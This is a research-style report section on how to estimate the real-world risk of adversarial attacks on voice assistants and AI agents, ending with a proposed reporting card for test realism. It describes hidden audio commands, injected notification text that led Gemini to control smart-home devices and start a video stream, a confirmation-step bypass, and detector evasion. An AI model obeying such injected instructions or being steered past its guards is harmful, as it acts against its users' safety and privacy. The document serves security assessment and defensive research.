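Here *A* is the number of attacks, *D* is the average number of devices each attack reaches, *p* is the end-to-end success rate per device, and *L* is the average loss per success. If nobody attacks a product, there is no harm even if *p* is 50%. Attacks with a *p* of 0.1% that reach a million devices succeed on about 1,000 of them.

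Attack tests on voice agents measure *p*, or part of it, and provide no information about *A*. Hidden text on web pages makes a useful comparison, because researchers have measured both how common it is and how often it works. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, about 8 in a million. In 5,200 trials, they asked 13 language models to summarise pages containing such instructions. The models obeyed at most 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 0.2% to 1.1% of the time when the page kept its structure.

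At a compliance rate of 1%, an agent that read pages at random would obey a hidden instruction about once in every 12 million pages. This figure is rough because real agents don't choose pages at random and the search could find only familiar wordings. Many of the instructions were defensive. In the full collection of about 15,400, roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data and 3,000 to identify AI crawlers.

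### Multiplying the stages

Without a test of the finished product, an assessor has to build *p* from rates for separate stages. The earlier formula, *a* × *m* × *g*, had three factors. Splitting *m* into success on a test model and transfer to the product, and *g* into guards and user, gives five:

*p* = P(*F*) × P(*R* | *F*) × P(*T* | *F*, *R*) × P(*G* | *F*, *R*, *T*) × P(*U* | *F*, *R*, *T*, *G*)

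*F* means that the attack works as a file on the test model, *R* that it still works after playback in the room, and *T* that it also works on the product's own model. *G* means that the action gets past the guards, and *U* that the user does not stop it. The vertical bar means "given that", so P(*R* | *F*) is the share of attacks that survive playback among those that worked as files.

Because of these conditions, an assessor cannot simply multiply rates from separate papers. Suppose 100 clips all work as files. One paper finds that 50 of them survive playback, and another finds that 50 of them transfer to a commercial model. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 25 clips that do both. The true number could be anywhere from 0, if none of the clips that survive playback transfer, to 50, if the same clips pass both tests.

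Separate papers rarely test the same clips, and a guard's effect can depend on the attack. The screening guard VoiceShield reduced successful attacks to 2.3% of their unguarded number for one kind of jailbreak and to 96% for another. An assessor who used the figure for the wrong kind of jailbreak could be off by a factor of about 42.

Multiplying can also count a stage twice. The success rate of about 60% for inaudible commands on the Doubao phone already reflects the effects of playback, the phone's model and any guards that were active during an open session. Reducing it again to account for the room would make the estimate too low.

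Some published rates meet part of the requirement. Chen and colleagues tested transfer to hosted models using trials that had succeeded on an open model, so their transfer rates are conditional on *F*. The rates are not conditional on *R*, because the audio was sent as files. Clips that still work when played aloud in a kitchen may be cruder and louder than the average clip, and may transfer better or worse.

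The chain also leaves out attacks that fail on the test model but would work on the product. This matters little when the file rate is 90%, but it can matter more when the rate is 10%, because most attacks then fail on the test model.

### An invented example

Suppose an attacker hides a command for smart speakers in a radio programme. Every number in this table is invented. The last two columns give a plausible range for each stage, assuming nobody has measured it on the product.

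| Stage | Rate, given success so far | Running product | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as a file on an open model | 0.90 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Still works after playback in the room | 0.5 | 45% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Also works on the product's model | 0.4 | 18% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Gets past the guards | 0.3 | 5.4% | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| User is inattentive and does not stop it | 0.5 | 2.7% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
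| End-to-end success rate | | 2.7% | 0.009% | 47% |

A file rate of 90% gives an end-to-end rate of 2.7%, but the ranges for the individual stages allow anything from about 0.009% to 47%. The highest estimate is more than 5,000 times the lowest, even though no single stage looks extremely uncertain.

Further work on the file rate would barely help, because raising it from 0.90 to 1.00 would only change the central estimate from 2.7% to 3.0%. The guards have the widest range, with a high value 16 times the low one. If a tester measured the guards on the real product and got 0.3, the end-to-end range would shrink to between 0.05% and 17%. That is still wide, but a week of testing the guards would narrow the range far more than a week of running more files.

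The extremes are unlikely because they require all four unknown rates to be at their lowest or all at their highest. If each rate is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, and the four are independent, about nine in ten combinations give an end-to-end rate between 0.08% and 5%. But the rates are probably not independent, because a well-funded attacker can prepare for the room, the product and the guards at the same time, which would push several of them up together.

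### Many devices or many tries

If 1,000 devices are switched on and within earshot of the broadcast, a rate of 2.7% gives 27 expected successes. The guard rate already covers the wake word, so the device count doesn't need to account for it.

The average of 27 holds whether or not the devices behave independently, but the spread around it depends on whether they do. Suppose all 1,000 devices are the same product with the same software, so that the clip either works on their shared model or doesn't. The transfer rate of 0.4 then means a 40% chance that the clip works on that model. The attacker has a 40% chance of about 68 successes and a 60% chance of none, so a vendor who plans for 27 would be wrong in either case.

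The same problem affects repeated attempts. Twenty independent attempts on one device, each with a 2.7% chance of success, give a 42% chance of at least one success. If a clip either transfers to a product's model or never does, the chance falls to 30%, because repeating a clip that doesn't transfer won't make it work. The 42% also assumes that the owner tolerates all 20 attempts.

Real audiences can be far larger than 1,000. Half of US internet households own a smart speaker or smart display, according to Parks Associates research described in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). If a million internet households played the programme, and each household that owned a device had one in the room, about 500,000 devices would hear it. The central rate would give 13,500 successes, and the lowest rate in the table would give 45. The true number of devices would be smaller, because some speakers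 are in other rooms and owners have different products.

Expected harm also depends on how many homes have a product the attack works on. Amazon accounts for 78% of recent smart display purchases in the same research, so a clip that worked on Amazon's displays could affect many homes at once. Even a clip with a high success rate in the laboratory would reach few homes if it only worked on a rare product.

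### When a low rate matters

The figures in the next table are also invented. Each attack reaches 1,000 devices.

| Result | Success rate | Expected successes | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lamp turns on | 47% | 470 | $0.10 | $47 |
| The device orders something the owner has to return | 2.7% | 27 | $10 | $270 |
| The device makes a large payment to the attacker | 0.1% | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

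The lamp attack succeeds 470 times as often as the payment attack, but the payment attack's expected loss is more than 400 times as large, so a product team that fixed weaknesses in order of success rate would address the lamp attack first.

A vendor can also reduce the loss without changing the success rate that an attack benchmark measures. With a $100 spending limit, the payment attack would still succeed once per 1,000 devices, but the expected loss would fall from $20,000 to $100.

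Severity can depend on what happens outside the device. If a broadcast unlocks 27 front doors and a burglar happens to be near one door in a thousand, the expected number of burglaries is 0.027. A burglar who stands outside one house and makes 20 attempts has a 42% chance of getting in. The targeted attack opens far fewer doors but is about 16 times as likely to lead to a burglary.

Some harms, such as a stranger watching live video from someone's phone, have no obvious monetary value. An assessor can report the expected number of these events separately instead of converting them to money.

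### What has happened so far

Publicly known cases of sound or hidden instructions triggering a voice assistant include accidents, stunts and research. The table also lists one recent crime committed with a cloned voice, to show how criminals have used hostile audio.

| Case | Kind | What reached the assistant | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego news programme, January 2017 | Accident | A presenter's words on television | Some speakers tried to order dollhouses |
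| Burger King advertisement, April 2017 | Advertising stunt | A scripted question on television | Google Home speakers responded |
| Taco Bell drive-through, 2025 | Prank | A customer's order for 18,000 cups of water | The ordering agent seemingly crashed |
| Gemini on Android, disclosed June 2026 | Research demonstration | Text in phone notifications | Researchers controlled smart-home devices and started a video stream |
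| Italian bank, reported September 2026 | Crime | Nothing, because the targets were people | Criminals moved €95 million |

In the San Diego case, a presenter discussing a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Alexa repeated the order on air. *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* (Hackett, 2017) reports that a handful of viewers said their Echo speakers had tried to buy a dollhouse, though the presenter did not think any device had completed a purchase. The broadcast could trigger these attempts because Amazon enabled voice purchasing by default and the speakers did not distinguish between voices.

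The broadcast got past the wake-word stage in some homes, but the confirmation stage probably stopped it from placing any orders. Amazon told the fact-checking site Snopes that a customer had to answer "yes" before a voice purchase went through. Snopes tried to reproduce the story on two devices, was always asked to confirm before a purchase, and found no confirmed case of the broadcast causing an order. A test that counted activations would have given a very different rate from one that counted completed purchases.

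The public record of this event is inconsistent. The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, includes an article saying that the presenter's words caused numerous orders. Anyone who estimates losses from such a catalogue should check what each report established.

Three months later, Burger King deliberately used the same route. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes an actor who looks into the camera and asks Google what a Whopper is. The request was harmless, and Google appears to have stopped its speakers from responding to the ad the same day. A vendor can quickly block a known broadcast, which limits how long a widely heard clip keeps working, though one that few people notice might last longer.

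The customer in the Taco Bell case used plain speech and needed no hidden sound or knowledge of the model. A limit on quantities in the ordering tool would probably have prevented the problem. BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reports that the chain had introduced voice ordering at more than 500 locations since 2023, and reconsidered its use after videos of the mistakes drew millions of views. The AI Incident Database's heading for the BBC report describes a viral prank. The closest laboratory result is the resource abuse in *Aegis*, where callers kept an agent busy with irrelevant requests.

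### The Gemini disclosure

The most serious recent demonstration against a voice assistant used written messages rather than hostile sound. On 3 June 2026, the security company SafeBreach described attacks on Gemini's voice assistant through WhatsApp, Slack and SMS. Gemini took in text written by strangers when it read a phone's notifications aloud. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) lists the demonstrated consequences, which included control of smart-home devices, a live video stream through Zoom, false messages that seemed to come from trusted contacts, and false information saved in Gemini's long-term memory.

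An audio success rate does not measure this route. The microphone picked up only the user's innocent speech, while the hostile instruction arrived as text. Even if a tester had played thousands of hostile clips to the phone and every one had failed, the phone would still have been vulnerable to the text instruction. An assessor therefore needs a separate *p* for each way into the product, with its own estimates of *A* and *D*. An attacker using notifications can reach a phone anywhere, without a loudspeaker in the room.

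The disclosure also shows how quickly a guard's measured performance can go out of date. SafeBreach had previously attacked Gemini through calendar invitations, and Google had added defences. When the researchers tried a known method of delaying an action until the user's next reply, Gemini refused every time. They then found a variation that exploited the confirmation step, which probably prevented the dollhouse orders. The user said "yes" to a harmless question, and Gemini treated the answer as consent to something else.

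The user stage also depended on the setting. SafeBreach notes that people often have notifications read aloud when they aren't holding the phone, such as while driving, so they won't see anything suspicious on the screen. A success rate for this stage measured with volunteers looking at their phones could be much too low for drivers. SafeBreach demonstrated the working attacks but gave no success rate, so the disclosure doesn't establish how reliable they were.

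SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, more than six months before publication, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in the real world, according to TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users*.

Even so, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the flaw as *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026). The researchers exploited it only in a demonstration, so counting every entry in the database as an attack on the public would overstate the number of attacks.

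### Whether attackers need hidden sound

None of the cases above involved a criminal playing hidden sound to a voice agent, possibly because criminals have easier methods. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers usually defeat machine learning systems with simple tactics. Most of the finely tuned audio attacks described earlier depend on computing gradients, which show how each tiny change to an input would affect a model's output.

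Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database and found no real incident that involved this kind of calculation, according to slides for a 2023 conference talk. They also obtained data from a security company with a detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

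Other examples concern the effort and money an attack takes. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them, much as a hostile sound has to pass every stage of a voice agent. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the human time an attack takes. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money.

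The success rate, *p*, can affect the number of attacks, because it helps determine whether an attack earns more than it costs. Suppose a hidden clip takes $5,000 of skilled work to make and each success brings in $100. If *p* is 2.7%, one broadcast to 1,000 devices earns $2,700 on average, so a rational attacker would not make the clip for a single broadcast. Three broadcasts would earn $8,100 on average, which makes the clip worthwhile. A guard that halved *p* could therefore cut expected harm by much more than half if attackers gave up as a result. A rise in *p* could more than proportionally increase expected harm by attracting more attacks.

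Another review supports the sceptical view of hidden attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the research organisation MITRE. It finds that academics ran some of them without malice, and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

Recent crimes also suggest that deceiving people is still profitable. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* describes how criminals moved €95 million out of an Italian bank, and Huffman's *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (2026) reports that the FBI has received more than 22,000 complaints that mention AI. These crimes show that criminals are willing to use synthetic speech. They could try the same voice clone on a bank's automated agent, which would not require finely tuned changes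 to the audio.

Attackers' preference for simple methods is therefore a better reason to discount finely tuned clips than to discount the risk from voice agents in general. Walker and colleagues make a similar point about the plain commands they played through doors and windows. They accept that a burglar is more likely to force a door than to attempt complex hacking, but speaking a command requires no hacking, and a portable loudspeaker cost about $50. They tested older smart speakers, so their success rates may not apply to current ones, but the attack is still cheap to try.

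### What few reports can show

The lack of reported attacks may partly reflect poor detection. If an attack makes a smart speaker unlock a door, the owner may assume the speaker malfunctioned, and a bank may record a successful attack on its voice agent as ordinary fraud. Grosse et al., in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, collected only 32 security incidents involving AI and found that published accounts omit crucial information about the company and its system.

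A lack of public reports is strong evidence against frequent attacks only if successful attacks usually become public. If each successful attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, there would be only a 3% chance that five successes would all go unreported. With a 10% chance of each becoming public, 28 successes would all go unreported 5% of the time, and with a 1% chance, the same would be true of about 298.

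People are probably more likely to report a broadcast attack than a targeted one. When many smart speakers respond to the same programme, viewers can compare experiences, as they did in San Diego, whereas a single householder has nobody to compare with. The small number of reported incidents is therefore stronger evidence that hostile broadcasts are rare than that attacks on individual homes or callers are.

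Agents' limited abilities may also explain the shortage of attacks. Google scanned an archive of the public web for hidden instructions and found mostly simple attempts, including pranks and efforts to promote a business. It saw no significant number of advanced attacks, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted published research on a large scale. Google adds that compromised AI systems were poor targets in the past because they often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

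This explanation fits voice agents well. The speakers of 2017 could shop and switch on lights, while Siri AI, in beta only since September 2026, can act across a phone's apps. Several years without attacks on weaker products are poor evidence about a new one. However, the 32% rise concerns text on web pages, and Google says its scan missed major social media sites and might miss unusual wordings. The rise is a reason to expect more attempts on agents in general, but it doesn't show that any of those attempts will use sound.

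Attackers can also reuse a gradient-based attack without computing the gradient themselves. Of the web instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, 95% came from just 54 templates. If someone published an audio clip that worked on a popular product, others could copy it just as easily, and the effort of creating it would no longer deter them.

For now, plain speech, cloned voices and hidden text deserve more weight in an estimate of *A* than finely tuned audio, because people already use them and they cost less. How much more is a matter of judgement. Apruzzese and colleagues end their slides on whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

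A company that cannot estimate *A* can work backwards from the loss it would tolerate. Suppose a successful attack on its phone agent costs $20,000 and the company could accept an expected loss of $54,000 a year. At a success rate of 2.7%, each attempt costs $540 on average, so the company could tolerate 100 attempts a year. With the full range from the invented example, the limit could be anywhere from 5 to 30,000 attempts. A call centre might plausibly receive 5 hostile calls in a year, so this company would need to narrow its estimate of *p* before relying on the agent to move money.

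## A standard for reporting threat realism

An assessor who wants to use a published success rate as *p* needs to know how the researchers measured it. Existing standards call for some of this information, but none covers the whole path from the attacker's loudspeaker to the voice agent's harmful action.

### What existing standards require

The closest existing standard is ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), which covers how to test whether a biometric system, such as a fingerprint reader or a speaker check, can detect a fake. Testers measure the success rate of each kind of fake separately. They can then report the highest rate among the kinds available to an attacker with given skills and resources.

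In the standard's example, testers try ten kinds of fake on two systems. The first system detects every fake of nine kinds and none of the tenth, for an average of 90%. The second detects 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind will get past it every time.

The standard also defines two error rates for genuine users, one for attempts that the system mistakes for attacks and another for attempts that get no response. A combined measure adds the share of impostors accepted to the share of genuine users rejected, so a system that rejects everybody scores 100% rather than the perfect 0% it would get if only accepted impostors were counted.

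ISO/IEC cautions that an error rate above zero only proves that a fake can succeed. Another tester might get a higher or lower rate, and even a slight change to the hardware or software could make earlier measurements useless.

The standard's main gap for voice agents is that it deals with attacks at the capture device, such as a microphone, and excludes the security of the system as a whole. At a bank, it would cover a cloned voice that fools the speaker check, but not what the caller then persuades the agent to do. It also would not cover a hidden command in an uploaded podcast.

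Speaker verification researchers also have shared tests, the ASVspoof competitions, in which teams try to distinguish genuine speech from fakes in a common set of recordings. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes an edition with two tracks. The "logical access" track represents remote services such as telephone banking, and supplies synthetic or converted speech as if it had already passed the microphone. The "physical access" track represents a fixed microphone, such as one on a warehouse door, and contains replayed speech under 243 conditions, with nine types of attack in each of 27 acoustic environments.

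Keeping the conditions separate is a good model for reporting tests of voice agents, but the track names are less worth copying. The organisers simulated all the replayed speech to control the conditions more closely, so "physical" describes the situation the recordings imitate, not a test with a loudspeaker in a room.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) provides a vocabulary for describing attacks, but not a test. It classifies attacks by criteria that include the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, it also covers direct and indirect prompt injection and AI agents. A voice-agent study can use this vocabulary to describe the attacker, but would still need to report test conditions such as how far away the loudspeaker was.

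Software vendors often rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines answers to fixed questions into a severity score from 0 to 10. Version 4.0, from 2023, includes questions about whether the attacker needs network or physical access and whether a user has to take part. These questions fit audio attacks badly, because an attacker with a loudspeaker in the next room uses no network and never touches the device. CVSS also has no entry for how often an attack works, so an attack that opens a lock once in 50 attempts could get the same score as one that opens it every time.

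Recent guidance on AI red-team results, such as the 2026 papers by Chouldechova and colleagues and by Kaur, covers judges, comparisons and sample sizes, but not physical test conditions such as rooms and microphones.

### What "digital" and "physical" leave out

Papers on audio attacks often reduce the test conditions to a single label. For example, Jin and colleagues compare 11 methods in a table that labels five as digital only and six as both digital and physical. A reader can't tell from the "both" label whether the sound crossed 10 centimetres or 10 metres, whether it reached a finished product, or how often the attack worked.

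*AudioJailbreak* has a similar table with an over-the-air column, but readers need a footnote to interpret it. Two earlier methods have a mark in that column, although according to the footnote, their developers played the attacks only to GPT-4o and did nothing to make them robust to playback.

Some labels make a test sound more realistic than it was, as with the simulated over-the-air tests in *AS2T*. In *SoundBreak*, "physically realistic conditions" means that the researchers added a modelled room response to the audio.

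Even two tests that deserve the same label may not be comparable. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* reports a word error rate of 74.82% for one of its attacks in an office, almost the same as the 74.0% that Schönherr and colleagues measured in a different office. It warns against reading much into the match, because the speech recogniser, recordings, microphone, loudspeaker and room all differed.

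### A one-page report card

The report card below is a proposal, and no standards body has endorsed it. Its 14 fields should fit on one page at the end of a paper. The tester fills in one card for each headline figure. They write "not applicable" where a field has no meaning, such as room noise in a file test, and leave a field blank only if the information is missing.

| Field | What to enter | Misreading it prevents |
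|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge and access | What the attacker knew about the target, and about any other model used to prepare the attack | Any outsider could do the same |
| Delivery route | Every step between the attacker's sound and the model | A simulated room, or a recording fed back as a file, was a live attack |
| Sound level | Decibels at the source and at the device's microphone, for the attack and the user | An attack that is faint in the file is faint in the room |
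| Distance and angle | Positions of the attacker's loudspeaker, the user and the device | An attack that works beside the device works across a room |
| Room and noise | Size, reverberation time, and type and level of noise | A result from a quiet office holds in a kitchen |
| Device and processing | Loudspeaker, microphone and any noise suppression or voice detection | A research microphone behaves like the product's |
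| Product version and date | Exact version, settings and test dates | The figure still applies after an update |
| Guards active | Each guard on, off or absent, and whether the attacker prepared for it | The rate for a bare model is the rate for the product |
| User present | A live person, a recording or nobody, and who could have noticed | Nobody would notice the attack |
| Success criterion | The outcome that counted, and who or what checked it | Matching text was a completed action |
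| Attempts | Tries allowed per goal, and whether one success was enough | A rate of 70% means that seven tries in ten worked |
| Trials | Successes and totals as counts, exclusions, numbers of clips and rooms, and an interval | Ten reruns of one clip are ten separate attacks |
| Benign baseline | Ordinary requests completed under the same conditions | A device that could not hear the attack resisted it |
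| Failures at each stage | How many attempts stopped at the session, tool call, confirmation and action | A guard stopped attempts that had already failed earlier |

The first field needs a description because labels such as white-box are too coarse. Chen and colleagues attacked hosted models with clips they had made on open models. They had full access to the open models and none to the hosted ones, so both white-box and black-box apply. The terms are also easy to confuse. At one point Jin and colleagues define white-box as having no access to the target's parameters, which is the opposite of the usual meaning and presumably a slip.

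Reporting sound levels takes little space. Szurley and Kolter reported a noise floor of 36 decibels in their echo-free chamber and an average of 66.7 decibels at the microphone in a test with two loudspeakers. A reader can see from this that the conditions were easy, with the sound about 30 decibels above the noise and almost no reflections. The card should also give the level at the source, because that affects who notices the attack. Cullen and colleagues use a two-part signal-to-noise ratio to separate the two effects for the same reason.

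*An Integrated Algorithm* found that preparing attacks with one simulated room worked about as well as preparing them with 32 or 128, and suggests that the relative positions of loudspeaker and listener matter more than the room's specifications. Schönherr and colleagues gave the floor areas of their three rooms, from about 31 to 77 square metres, and tested with and without a direct line of sight. The field for distance and angle should also record whether anything stood between loudspeaker and microphone.

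The field for guards includes the attacker's preparation because it can greatly change the result. Chen and colleagues tested one detector that looked for unusual patterns in how the model divided its attention between the audio and the user's request. It caught 93% of hostile clips, but only 69% of clips adjusted to evade it. Those adjustments lowered the attack's success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

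Claims about users often rest on estimates. *AudioJailbreak* argues that a victim is unlikely to find the delay before a reply suspicious, because it totals 925 to 1,925 milliseconds and people tolerate about two seconds. The components it lists add up to as much as 2,025 milliseconds, and no live user was waiting for an answer in the over-the-air test. An entry such as "recorded user, no listener" would show that the claim was untested.

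The abstract of the same paper states that the attack can jailbreak GPT-4o-Audio, but that claim depends heavily on what counts as success. When the researchers requested harmful content, the success rate on that model was 0%. The attack succeeded only in the other scenario, in which a third party makes the model answer an innocent question with a rude refusal. That worked at least once in ten tries for 13% to 34% of questions, depending on the open model used to make the clips. A vendor would want to know about both results, but would probably fix a leak of harmful content more urgently than a rude reply.

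Excluding requests can also leave too few for a percentage to mean much. In the transfer tests from *AudioJailbreak*, clips made on Qwen-Audio succeeded at least once for 100% of the requests put to SALMONN. The researchers had sensibly excluded requests that succeeded without an attack, but every figure of this kind for SALMONN is a multiple of one-third, so probably only three requests were left. Three successes out of three are consistent with a true rate as low as 29%.

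### Completed cards for three studies

The next table applies the card to one headline figure from each of three studies. An empty cell means the paper doesn't report that information. The intervals were calculated for this report from the published rates and totals, assuming independent trials.

| Field | Sadasivan and colleagues, prepared clip | *AudioJailbreak*, Qwen-Audio | Chen and colleagues, Voxtral Small |
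|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 100% over the air | 70% over the air | 41% for tool misuse |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | Full access to the target | Full access to the target | Full access to a related open model, none to the target |
| Delivery route | Laptop loudspeaker, phone recording, file to model | Loudspeaker, phone microphone, model | File through a programming interface |
| Sound level | | | Not applicable |
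| Distance and angle | | 1 m; attack and user on the same side, 60° apart | Not applicable |
| Room and noise | | 10 × 4 × 3.5 m; four kinds of noise, no decibels | Not applicable |
| Device and processing | HP Chromebook and iPhone 15; no processing details | Xiaodu X9 Pro and iPhone 15 Plus; no processing details | No device; no details of the vendor's processing |
| Product version and date | Qwen2-Audio; no test date | Qwen-Audio; no test date | "Voxtral-Small-latest"; no test date |
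| Guards active | None | | |
| User present | Nobody | Questions from a second loudspeaker, no listener | Instructions from datasets, no listener |
| Success criterion | Output contains the exact phrase | Reply begins with a fixed refusal | Valid tool call with the attacker's details |
| Attempts | One recording, ten model runs | Ten, with one success enough | One |
| Trials | 10 of 10 runs; no interval for other clips or rooms | 70% of about 50 questions; 55–82% | 41% of 50 preselected trials; 28–55% |
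| Benign baseline | | | |
| Failures at each stage | | | |

The last two rows are empty for all three figures, so readers can't tell how well any of these systems handled ordinary requests under the same conditions, or where the failed attempts stopped. Chen and colleagues did separate the stages in their local tests, so they could probably have filled in the last row for the hosted model too.

The card for Sadasivan and colleagues shows that "100% over the air" refers to one recording made at an unknown distance and volume. The paper's conclusion, however, describes an attack on an innocent user's device.

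*AudioJailbreak* describes its test room most fully, and its 70% attack success rate is a fair headline figure because it comes from the harder of two loudspeaker arrangements. But readers need the distance, angle and number of attempts to interpret that figure, because rates on the same model ranged from 22% to 100% with other distances, positions and counting rules.

On the card for the hosted model, a 41% success rate over 50 trials would mean 20.5 successes, so the figure must be an average or come from a different total. A count of successes and trials would have made the figure clear.

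### Wording a claim

The most important fields can fit in one short, accurate sentence in an abstract or press release. The table gives examples for an attack that tries to open a smart lock. All the figures are invented.

| Test | Wording that the result supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| File to an open model | "Supplied as files, the clips made the open model call the unlock tool in 90 of 100 trials." | "Smart speakers obey hidden commands." |
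| File to a hosted model | "Of 50 clips that worked on an open model, 20 also worked on the vendor's hosted model on 3 November." | "The attack works on 40% of commercial voice agents." |
| Simulated room | "The clips worked in 120 of 200 simulated rooms. Nobody played them aloud." | "The attack works over the air." |
| Playback to a bare model | "Played 2 metres from a phone in one office, the clips worked in 18 of 40 plays, with no product guards." | "The attack takes over phones." |
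| Complete product | "With default settings, 3 of 60 attempts opened the test lock (5%, 95% interval 1–14%)." | "One home in 20 is at risk." |
| Incident in use | "The vendor's logs confirm that the broadcast opened two customers' locks." | "Criminals are using this attack widely." |

The phrase "real-world" fits only results in the last two rows. By this standard, Chen and colleagues' tests show that models hosted on vendors' servers made unauthorised calls to tools set up for testing.

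### Separate fields or a single score

A single realism score would help a manager who has 40 reported weaknesses to rank and is unlikely to read 40 cards. A journal or buyer could also require a minimum score. The popularity of CVSS suggests that people will accept a rough number if it helps them decide what to fix first. A score would also encourage researchers to improve their tests, since they would not want to score lower than their rivals.

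Realism depends on the product, which makes it hard to score. Suppose a test earns one point each for using a loudspeaker, a commercial model, active guards and a live user. All three headline figures in the completed cards would score 1 out of 4. *AudioJailbreak* gets its point for the loudspeaker, which is irrelevant to an assistant that summarises uploaded files. The hosted test gets its point for the commercial model and is by far the most useful of the three to that assistant's maker. Different weights would not solve this, because weights that suit the assistant would be wrong for a smart speaker.

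A test can also score well even when a missing condition rules out any conclusion about the product. A test with a real room, a real phone and a live user, but with the guards switched off, would score 3 out of 4 even if the wake word alone would have stopped every attempt.

Separate fields are therefore the better basis for a published standard. A company can still use the completed card to calculate a score for its own product, with weights that match its microphones, guards and users. CVSS similarly lets organisations adjust a score to their own environment. Anyone who publishes such a score should print the card beside it, so that readers with a different product can apply their own weights.

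### Objections

The first objection is that the card takes too much work. Most of it records things the tester already knows, such as the model, the number of tries and the distance to the loudspeaker, so filling it in should take less than an hour. The benign baseline and the stage-by-stage log require extra work during the test. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of attack takes even more work because, as ISO/IEC points out, the number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of kinds. A laboratory that can't run that many trials can test one kind of attack properly and report that it tested only that kind.

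A completed card might also help attackers, since it shows where to put a loudspeaker and which guards to avoid. This is a serious concern when a product has an unfixed weakness, so the tester can give distances as ranges and withhold details of the guards until the vendor has had time to respond. The ASVspoof organisers set a precedent for delay when they withheld a detailed description of the 2019 recordings until the evaluation was over, although they did so to keep the attacks unfamiliar to the teams. For much published research, however, the card adds little to what attackers can already get. Chen and colleagues reported their findings to Microsoft and Mistral but also released their code and data, which are far more useful to an attacker than a note of the test conditions.

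If a vendor won't reveal its model version, filters or audio processing, the tester can write "vendor did not disclose" and give the exact dates, region and product name, so that the vendor could identify the version later. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that API access limits what outsiders can learn. An undisclosed field should lower confidence in the result but not be held against the researcher. A card with five such entries might persuade a large customer to question the vendor.

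The most worrying objection is that journals might use the card to reject tests with low realism, which can give vendors an early warning. In file tests, *AudioJailbreak* found that Meta's content filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged none of the rude refusals that third-party clips had caused. The researchers found this without a smart speaker or a room and reported it to Meta. If they had waited for an end-to-end test, Meta would have learned of the gap later, and criminals might have found it first.

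A standard should therefore require a complete card without setting a minimum level of realism. Reviewers could reject a paper for presenting a simulation as a physical test, but not for clearly reporting a simulation. The ISO/IEC principle that a success proves only that an attack can work supports publishing these early results, because whether a new kind of attack can work is often what a vendor most needs to know.

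### A minimum for small laboratories

A small laboratory could start with six fields that take almost no effort to report: the attacker's knowledge and access, the delivery route, the version and date, the success criterion, the number of attempts, and the trial results as counts. These are enough to distinguish a file test from a product test and to recalculate most success rates.

If the test uses a loudspeaker, the laboratory should also report its distance and angle, the sound level at the microphone, which guards were active, and whether a user was speaking. A tape measure and an inexpensive sound level meter are enough to measure the distance and sound level. Ten ordinary requests from the user's position would provide a rough benign baseline. If the device misses eight of them, a low attack success rate is poor evidence that it is secure.
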